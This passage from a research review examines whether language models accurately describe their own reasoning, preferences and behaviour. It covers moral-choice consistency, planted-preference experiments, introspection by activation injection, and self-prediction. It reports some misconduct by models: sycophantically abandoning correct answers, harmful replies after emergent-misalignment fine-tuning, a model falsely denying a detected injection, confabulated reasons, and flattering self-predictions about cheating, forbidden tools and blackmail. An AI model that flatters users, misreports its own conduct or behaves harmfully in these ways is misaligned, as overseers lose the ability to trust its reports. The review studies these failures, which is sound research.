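| Probability of choosing | First set | Second set | Average |
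|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first set, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The second set reverses each of these preferences. The average ranks A first, B second, and C third.

Averaging over the two orders cancels the effect of position, and the shared ranking may be a real overall tendency. But a tendency that describes thousands of decisions reasonably well can still fail to predict the particular decision an operator is about to rely on.

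Context cannot easily explain the circles, because the model judged the same seven descriptions throughout each set. One could object that a comparison brings out different features of an act depending on what it is compared with, and a few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, have argued that "better than" need not be transitive. A stronger objection is that the researchers had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models that think before they answer would produce fewer circles or more. They could not test Claude models, which do not provide the probabilities.

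### Combining good and bad acts

Anyone who claims to weigh considerations also implies that several count at once. But a model could produce a perfect ranking by looking only at the worst thing in each case. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first had ten models compare people who had each done one thing, such as returning a lost wallet, and say which person was morally better. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which wins raise a rating and losses lower it. The models then compared people who had each done two things.

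The sum of the ratings for a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the people. One act rarely determined a person's rating alone, which fits the idea of weighing. But the ratings were not purely additive. A person with one extremely good act and one minor wrong was rated 35 points higher on average than a person with two minor good acts, although the sums were almost equal. This effect was small, equivalent to about a 55% chance of winning a direct comparison, but it appeared in all ten models. When 25 people judged five such pairs, they agreed with the models in 62% of their choices.

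Giving extra weight to an extreme act is still weighing, so this result would contradict a model's account of its reasoning only if that account described adding up considerations equally. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models how they combine acts. They also note that almost any rule in which both acts count would predict the ratings fairly well. Each person has exactly two acts, so the sum and the average rank people in the same order, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. With a third act, the two could differ. For example, returning a wallet after two heroic rescues would raise a person's total but lower their average.

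Elo ratings also rank every act on a single scale, even when the underlying choices are circular, and random ordering averages out the effect of position. The study can therefore show how models combine considerations on average while missing the instability that Wasson and colleagues found.

### What could count against "holistic weighing"

Holistic judgment is hard to test because almost any decision fits it. If a model puts honesty first in one case and kindness first in another, it can always point to some difference between the cases. But if a model claims to weigh everything relevant, irrelevant differences should not change its decision, and researchers can test whether they do.

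van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decided who was at fault in each. Another model then rewrote the stories in ways meant to preserve the dispute, and the researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict. When the models saw an identical story again, they disagreed with themselves about 8% of the time on average.

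| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message | 22.5% |
| Asking for no verdict, only a free reply | 55.0% |

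The models passed the simplest test, because irrelevant details changed their verdicts no more often than chance did. The effects of retelling a story are harder to interpret, because a narrator's tone can be evidence about how they treated someone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that even careful rewriting may change how deliberate an act seems. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. A judge who considers the whole account could defend that change, since the man's lack of self-doubt may be evidence of how he behaved.

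That defense does not apply to moving the same instructions to the system message, a part of the prompt that normally holds the operator's directions. The move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although its verdicts differed on only 3.9% of stories when they were repeated unchanged. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 11% and 6.2%, a difference that may not be real.

The last three rows of the table are not directly comparable with the first three. They come from 100 stories that the researchers selected so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. This overrepresents stories in which everyone or no one was at fault, and those verdicts were the least stable. Much of the 55% also does not represent reversed verdicts. When they were not told to judge, the models often offered support and practical advice, and 21% of the replies contained no clear verdict.

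Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions, so thinking longer did not remove the problem.

Researchers could make such tests fairer by first asking each model which details should affect its verdict. A model that had called the narrator's self-doubt irrelevant could not later justify a changed verdict by citing it as context. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva decided themselves which changes were irrelevant, so their results show that verdicts were unstable, but not that a model contradicted what it had said should matter.

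### Responsible but not penalized

Some apparent gaps disappear once the model has stated all of its principles. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a case in which two patients need the same kidney. One patient had no history of unhealthy behavior, while the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 versions in all.

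In closely related cases, the models rated the second patient's responsibility for such behavior at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as the human average of 4.42. But while 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the first patient, the reasoning versions of the models did so only 9.4% of the time and the other versions 24.7%. The models usually chose to decide at random.

This looks like a failure to act on a judgment only if being responsible for an illness means deserving lower priority for treatment. Many doctors and ethicists reject that inference, and so did the models. On average, they rated the unfairness of allocating by behavior at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. In most reasoning texts where a model judged the patient highly responsible but still allocated at random, it acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside on grounds of fairness. Hosseini and colleagues call the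 models internally consistent, and the gap they report is between models and people rather than between what a model says and what it does.

Turning on extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in five of the seven model families. The models still preferred random allocation, so the gap between their ratings and their allocations grew. If they had simply failed to connect the two, more reasoning should have narrowed the gap.

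Some versions may have contradicted their stated principles. Versions without reasoning gave the kidney to the first patient 37.4% of the time when the second had known the health risks, but 12.6% of the time when the second had no access to that information, so responsibility influenced some allocations. A version that was influenced this way broke its own principle if it also said that behavior should never matter. Checking whether any version did both would require separate results for each one, not averages.

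Another contrast is easier to defend. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku always allocated kidney and lung treatment at random, but chose the patient who had never smoked in 85% of hip-replacement trials. In the hip case, smoking made recovery from surgery harder but did not cause the disease. A model could refuse to hold past behavior against patients and still consider how much they would benefit from treatment. Someone who compared only the allocation rates would think the model had applied a principle to kidney and lung treatment and dropped it for hip replacements.

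### The same justification everywhere

Models' moral justifications sound much alike, whatever the problem. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of a man who considers stealing a drug to save his wife. AI judges sorted the justifications into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Justifications at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages to social expectations and rules, and those at the top two to abstract principles such as rights and human dignity.

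The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with roughly 20% among people. The average for each dilemma was between 5.28 and 5.61. Asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training teaches models the language of mature moral judgment without the reasoning that language normally expresses.

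Language that appears in almost every answer does little to explain any one decision, just as a recommender who calls every applicant outstanding does not help an employer choose. The repetition is not necessarily a fault, since a person who really cared about human dignity might mention it in all six dilemmas.

In some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers also found high-stage justifications for choices they considered more typical of lower stages. This result depends on assigning stages to choices, whereas Kohlberg's theory assigns them to the reasons people give. Someone can decide to steal a drug to save his wife because he values life or because he would be lonely without her, and can refuse to steal it for equally high- or low-stage reasons.

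The origin of the style is also uncertain. Kasat and colleagues concede that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what companies train models to write. As a partial control, they point to a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, which they say had less of this training and scored lower. But in their table its average stage is 5.33, higher than six of the other twelve models, including GPT-4o at 5.22.

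### Knowing what matters and acting on it

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that critics have underestimated what models understand. MoReBench is a set of moral cases for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should contain, and models' free-form answers had earlier met only about 60% to 75% of the requirements. Zhu and Lazar instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing a checklist. On 100 cases, checklists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' free-form answers covered 68% to 72%. A model may therefore be aware of a consideration that its answer omits.

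Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' requirements were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After AI models rewrote those requirements in more general terms, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The tests behind both results may have been too easy to separate models by ability. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, wrote checklists that covered 81% of the philosophers' points. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. It is also possible that small models are nearly as good at these tasks as the largest ones.

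Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into noticing the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing these, and making a recommendation that fits the result. The stated–revealed gap depends on the last step, which they acknowledge checklists cannot properly test. A model could list every consideration a philosopher would want and then choose based more on where the instructions appeared than on those considerations. Of the explanations in the first section, their evidence makes ignorance of the right principles less likely but does not rule out a failure to apply them.

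### A stated rule that can be checked exactly

A rule for sorting points on a graph, unlike a moral principle, is too precise to leave room for argument about what it implies. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 saw 60 labeled points that formed patterns such as circles, spirals or checkerboards, and labeled a grid of 400 new ones. For 20 patterns, the researchers also asked the model to predict labels and describe the rule it had used, then drew the boundary that the rule implied.

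In six of the 20 cases, the predictions and the stated rule both matched the data. In four, the predictions largely matched but the rule did not, so Claude had given a plausible description of a method that would have produced different labels. In the other ten, neither matched.

The four mismatches may have arisen because Claude labeled each new point roughly by copying the label of its nearest labeled neighbor. Across the patterns, its predictions agreed with this simple method about 91% of the time. A model that worked this way could label a spiral quite well without identifying it as a spiral, so it would have to come up with a shape when asked for a rule.

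Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that the explanations fail in 14 of the 20 tasks, but they count an explanation as failing when it doesn't describe the data. In the ten tasks where both the stated rule and the predictions were wrong, Claude may have accurately described a bad rule that it followed. The researchers judged the matches by eye and did not report how often the rule and the predictions agreed. They could measure this by applying each stated rule to the 400 points and counting how many of Claude's own labels it reproduces.

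## Experiments that plant a preference and ask the model to report it

In the studies covered so far, researchers had to infer a model's preferences from its choices before they could judge its description of them. Even an accurate description could have come from general knowledge of what most people prefer.

Planting a preference gets around both problems. Researchers pick a preference, fine-tune a model on choices that follow it without stating it, and then ask the model what it prefers. They know the right answer beforehand. If they also picked the preference at random, the model cannot guess it from general knowledge. For example, a model trained to choose cramped condos with low ceilings cannot work out that preference from what buyers usually want.

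### Predicting an answer and describing a habit

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its reply to a prompt, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct answers about its own behavior, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. Both then predicted the first model's behavior on new kinds of task. If the examples contained all the useful information, the second model should have done about as well as the first.

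Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did (49.4% versus 36.6%), so the advantage of self-prediction was not just due to one model being the better predictor. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behavior changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, although it had received no new training in prediction.

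A model could do this by working out its answer internally and reading off the relevant property, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. That would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites a further objection, that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones and a model is most similar to itself.

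The most relevant result for claims about reasoning style, such as "I hold my position when challenged", is negative. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o, which was trained on Llama's behavior, in predicting whether hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices and then asked them to describe how they choose between lotteries. The models described themselves as risk-seeking. As Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability*, the training examples contained no such description for the models to copy. But the label is too broad to show how much a model likes risk, or what it would give up to avoid it.

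### A hundred imaginary shoppers

Plunkett and colleagues planted more detailed preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and asked for numbers. They made up 100 shoppers, each of whom always chooses between two products of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses condos, and Thor chooses refrigerators. The products differ on five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random number from −100 to 100, called an attribute weight, which sets how much the attribute counts and in which direction. (Attribute weights are unrelated to the adjustable numbers in the network.) The shopper picks the product with the higher score,

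$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the attribute weight and $x_i$ is the product's value on that attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Here is an invented example with three attributes instead of five:

| Attribute | Attribute weight | Condo A: value | Condo A: points | Condo B: value | Condo B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space | −60 | 0.9 | −54 | 0.4 | −24 |
| Natural light | 80 | 0.7 | 56 | 0.5 | 40 |
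| Quiet | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Total | | | 8 | | 34 |

This Macbeth chooses condo B, although condo A is larger and brighter.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices for each shopper, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the products and the choice, but never the attribute weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per shopper, each in a separate conversation. From these, the researchers estimated the attribute weights the model was actually using. They did this with logistic regression, which finds the coefficients $\beta_i$ that best predict the choices:

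$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two products on attribute $i$. If quietness hardly affects the model's choices, its coefficient is close to zero. The estimated coefficients correlated at 0.84 with the planted attribute weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

Finally, the researchers showed the models pairs of products in new conversations and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. They did not ask the models to state a choice. They averaged ten reports per shopper. The models could not look back at their earlier choices because the new conversations did not include them.

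| Correlation between reported and actual attribute weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, with no planted preferences, reporting on the same shoppers | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other shoppers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody planted, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody planted, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

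The original models' figures show that common sense was almost no help with the planted preferences. After training on choices alone, the models reported them much better but still made many mistakes. If both sets of numbers followed bell curves centered on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that about a third of the reports had the wrong sign, so the model would say it wanted more of something it tended to avoid. Noise in the estimates explains only part of this. GPT-4o's estimates correlated 0.84 with the planted values, so correcting for their noise could raise the 0.54 to at most $0.54/0.84\approx 0.64$.

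To improve the reports, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The models had never seen correct reports for the shoppers in the test, so they had learned something general. They may have gained better access to their own preferences or learned how to use the scale. A model might report 80 for noise because noise matters a lot, when the right answer is −80 because it prefers less noise. Training on correct reports would fix that mistake and raise the correlation without teaching the model anything new about itself.

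The last two rows of the table matter most in practice, because most of a model's preferences in everyday use are not planted. These rows cover 100 new shoppers who appeared in none of the training examples, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Training on reports about the planted preferences clearly carried over to these shoppers. But their preferences are not random like the planted ones, so the model may choose and report according to the same general idea of what Jean Valjean would like, and another model with that idea might report the attribute weights equally well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports this concern, finding that a model's description of its ordinary behavior predicts other models' behavior nearly as well as it predicts the model's own.

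### How people do on the same task

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the best human result, a correlation of about 0.80. That result comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which people made 100 choices between homes to rent and then reported how much each of nine attributes had counted. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

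These averages are not directly comparable with the figures for models, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the attribute weights of all the shoppers. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could score close to 1 just by naming it. When Morris and colleagues analyzed everyone's answers together, the standardized slopes, which are roughly comparable to correlations, were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. On that basis, the trained models did about as well as people. However, the people had just made the choices and could remember them, while the models had been trained on correct answers.

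Morris and colleagues also asked outside observers to estimate a person's attribute weights from all of that person's choices, and paid them for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than those of the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people apparently knew something about their choices that observers could not see. The experiments with shoppers included no such comparison. One could give a second model the 50 choices made for Macbeth and ask it to estimate the attribute weights. If its estimates were as good as the first model's reports, the reports would not be privileged self-knowledge in the sense this report uses. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models have an advantage only over an observer who cannot sample their choices, because anyone who can sample them can estimate the attribute weights,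 as the researchers did.

People were much less accurate about their method of choosing than about what mattered to them. Morris and colleagues asked whether they had used shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute and ignoring the rest. Only 35% to 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Across the studies, only 40% of people made choices consistent with fully weighing the attributes.

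Many statements about reasoning style are claims about method. For example, "I weigh all the considerations" would be false if the model looked only at floor space. Plunkett and colleagues planted a weighted sum of attributes for every shopper and did not ask the models how they combined the attributes. Their results therefore support a claim like "light matters more to me than quiet" better than one like "I weigh all the considerations."

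### Reports that do not depend on the decision

Singh and colleagues call the shopper experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind but argue that it does not show where the model's reports come from. Fine-tuning may have stored a fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes large condos", as well as a tendency to choose small ones. The model could then retrieve the fact when asked, without observing how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible.

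In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the general problem causal bypassing, which happens when an intervention makes a report accurate without the report depending on the state it describes. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had already warned that their models' behavior and self-descriptions might be "two different effects of the same training data".

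A model's report of its preferences can match its choices because the report draws on whatever produces those choices, or because the model has stored a separate description that happens to agree with them. Changing the choices can help distinguish the two. A stored description is useful while it is accurate, but further training might change the choices and leave the description as it was. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test by changing GPT-4o's behavior, and its predictions of that behavior partly followed. The equivalent in the shopper experiment would be to retrain the model to make different choices for Macbeth and see whether the attribute weights it reports change too.

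Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its report comes from an internal representation that is about another internal state. They point out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity gets too large could be reliable without any such representation. That distinction matters to theories of mind, but someone who wants to rely on a model's description of its reasoning only needs the description to be right and to change when the reasoning does.

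### Looking for a shared cause inside the network

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, test whether a model's reports depend on the preferences they describe. They distinguish faithfulness, which they measure by the correlation between reported and actual attribute weights, from grounding. A report is grounded only if the process it describes causes the report.

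They repeated the shopper experiment with open Qwen3 models, training only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the network while the original weights stay fixed. The model with 32 billion weights learned to make the choices long before it could describe them. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the planted preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had still included no reports.

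The smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well but never learned to report them accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion weights even tended to be the opposite of their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain. When the researchers let the largest model reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. This was a single run, but it suggests that the model already had the information and could not use it when answering immediately.

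In the largest model, the preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers between the two checkpoints. When the researchers switched off the adapter a few layers at a time, the effect appeared five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint. They then retrained the model with 14 billion weights, and its reports became markedly more accurate when they allowed changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, but not when they allowed changes only in later layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference must sit early enough in the network for the layers that put information into words to use it.

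Their test for grounding compares the parts of the network that matter for choices with the parts that matter for reports. They trained 32 pairs of very small adapters, each pair on a new shopper. One adapter in each pair built on the version that reported accurately, the other on the version that did not. The researchers turned each adapter up gradually and estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's choices ($a_{\text{choice}}$) and in its reports ($a_{\text{report}}$). They then measured how alike the two lists of scores were:

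$$\text{similarity}=\frac{a_{\text{choice}}\cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{choice}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{report}}\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and around 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and ran the other task with them. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

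This makes it less likely that the accurate reporters stored one fact for choosing and a separate one for reporting. It does not show that they observe themselves deciding, because a model that looked up the same stored preference once to choose and again to report would show the same overlap. That model's reports would still be grounded, since changing the preference would change both its choices and its reports.

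All the accurate reporters were also built on the version with more training, so the overlap may come from the extra training rather than from accuracy. Among 100 shoppers built on the earlier version, those with more overlap gave only slightly more accurate reports ($r$ = 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero). The ranges of scores for the two groups of adapters also overlapped, so the test cannot yet be used to certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are accurate but ungrounded.

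The test doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it would be useful for claims that nobody can check against behavior. But to use it on the claim "I follow principles", researchers would need a task that isolates following a principle as cleanly as the condo choices isolate a preference for light.

### Models trained into and out of bad conduct

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-descriptions follow a much broader change in behavior. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in unrelated ways. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on trivia questions with wrong answers or on coding tasks with insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions of the same material. At each stage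 they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows averages across the three sizes.

| Training | Harm in replies | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
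| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between self-ratings and behavior was 0.79. But after retraining on correct trivia, self-ratings improved far more than behavior did. This mismatch was in the smaller models. The full-size GPT-4.1's score for harm in replies fell to 0.18, so the two smaller models must have averaged about 0.56. Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, which used only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. A model that is usually harmless could rate itself harmless and still get a high harm score.

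The high self-ratings after trivia training may also have a simple explanation. The researchers had trained these models to answer questions wrongly, and "harmful" is the wrong answer where the original model would answer "harmless". This doesn't explain why self-ratings also rose, though less, in the models trained on insecure code. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to describe itself as bad along with learning to behave badly, without examining itself. For example, a model playing a villain would probably call itself one.

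These ratings concern the model's character, not how it reaches decisions. An operator could treat a sudden rise in self-rated harm as a warning. But a low rating after a repair is not good evidence that the repair worked, as the results from the smaller models show.

### Planting a state without training

All of these experiments train a model, and the training might also have changed the model's self-description directly. Lindsey avoids this by changing a model's internal activity while it is running. He recorded the activity in Anthropic's Claude models as they prepared to discuss a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity in a separate conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Morris and Plunkett consider this the only kind of experiment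 so far that effectively rules out causal bypassing.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it reported the injection before mentioning the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model falsely denied detecting anything, though the influence was visible in the same reply, which added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better or worse.

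Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. They added trials that left the model's internal activity unaltered but used the prompt to tell it to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done reasonably well on the original task, often labeled these trials as injections too. When given a separate option for interference through the prompt, they still could not reliably tell the two apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual, rather than that someone had altered their internal activity. Claude might have passed these tests, but Singh and colleagues could not run them on it without access to its internal activity.

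In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect, so Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. But when Claude accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of bread. A model's report of what it intended can therefore have some basis in its internal state even when it invents the reason.

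Lindsey leaves open whether models could detect an injected preference or behavioral tendency. A model's claim that it stays open to argument describes something closer to a preference or tendency than to a single word.

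## How well models predict their own behavior

General knowledge of AI assistants was almost no help in predicting planted preferences, but it may be enough to predict the habits a model picks up in ordinary training. A model that predicts it would rarely help a user commit fraud is probably right, but it could predict this without knowing anything about itself, because AI assistants rarely do that. Evidence of self-knowledge has to show that a model's predictions fit its own behavior better than predictions based on general knowledge would.

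*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, is the largest test so far of how well models predict their own behavior. It compares fifteen ways of predicting how models behave on nine evaluations, which cover factual knowledge, giving way to a user, cheating for points, demographic bias, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's booking policy, handing customers over to a human, and serious misconduct such as blackmail. The paper tests twelve model setups. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

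### A model that expects never to give way

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. When it gets one right, the user insists that another option is correct. The evaluation measures how often the model then abandons its correct answer in each subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that its rate would be 0% in every subject, but it did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others.

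Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions mainly by their correlation with the measured rates. As with the questionnaires, predictions can correlate highly with the real rates without matching them, as long as the two rise and fall together. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't identify the subjects where it is weaker.

Llama predicted its own behavior better when it saw the actual questions and the user's objections, with a correlation of 0.20. But averaging how often the other models gave way in each subject produced a correlation of 0.37, without asking Llama anything.

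### Taking the self out of the question

The same comparison across all nine evaluations gives these averages:

| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
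| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves on the same items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Each comparison removes a different part of what self-knowledge might contribute to a prediction. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself changes only the subject of the question. If the predictions had relied on special self-knowledge, this change should have made them worse, but it did not. Using other models' answers tests whether it matters which model is asked. Using other models' behavior leaves out self-description and measures how well the situation alone predicts what a model does.

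Averaging cancels out individual errors, which gives the last two rows an advantage unrelated to information about the target model. The 0.35 therefore does not show that any one model predicts another's behavior better than that other model predicts its own. In the fairer one-to-one comparisons, when models were shown the test items, their answers about themselves correlated 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with the behavior of other models.

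Claude Sonnet 4 may also have used the measured rates better simply because it is a better reader. To check, Blandfort and Pawar gave each of the six smaller models the records of all six. The models predicted about equally well from their own record (0.24) and from the others' (0.25).

The generic question is flawed because a model asked what AI agents would do might work out what it would do itself and report that. In a preliminary test on factual knowledge, models predicted the scores of other, named models, and their predictions fit their own scores (0.28) better than the named models' scores (0.21). Rewording the question to remove the word "you" would not fix this, because the model still reads the item and can react to it.

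But if models were drawing on their own reactions, their answers should fit their own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior. In the final test, that advantage was only 0.02. For forbidden tools, it fell from 0.21 in preliminary data to −0.11, and for factual knowledge it fell from 0.17 to 0.03. The researchers had written down their main claims before scoring the final test, and they report that this one did not replicate.

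After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behavior, predictions made with the test items still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the model did, mostly because of the evaluations of demographic bias and sycophancy. This result is more favorable to self-knowledge, but the predictions may instead reflect something about the items that an average of other models doesn't capture. If the models had self-knowledge, those that rated themselves as riskier than AI agents in general should also have behaved worse than the other models, but the researchers found no such relationship.

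### How much there is to know

If all models behaved alike, none of this would count against self-knowledge, because there would be nothing individual for a model to know. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each model's behavior is its own:

$$\text{model-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling $c$ is the highest correlation we can expect from a perfect predictor, given that each rate comes from a limited number of trials. With $r=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, the share is $1-(0.5/0.8)^2 \approx 0.61$, so about 61% of the variation that researchers can measure reliably is not shared with the other models. Leaving out $c$ would give 75%, because some of the noise would be counted as variation specific to the model.

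The model-specific share was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, where models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.10 for cheating, 0.62 for forbidden tools, 0.76 for demographic bias and 0.97 for the airline's policy. Models predicted their factual knowledge best, with a correlation of 0.43 when they saw the questions, but almost nothing there was model-specific. Much of their behavior on the airline's policy apparently was, and the correlation was 0.11.

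The airline result alone is weak evidence, since the final test had only seven tasks and the models were given only the start of what became long conversations. The share is also an upper limit on a model's possible self-knowledge, because a model could have a stable habit that differs from other models' and still be unable to describe it. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

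These behaviors are also hard to predict in general. In one of the fifteen methods, an AI wrote new scenarios from the same descriptions, and the researchers observed the model's behavior in them. That behavior had a correlation of only 0.14 with the model's behavior on the original evaluations. An operator who distrusts a model's self-report might not learn more from a few improvised tests.

### Flattering predictions

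Models answered differently when asked about themselves, mostly by giving more flattering numbers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Showing them the exact items reduced the difference to 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher, so they were not simply choosing lower numbers.

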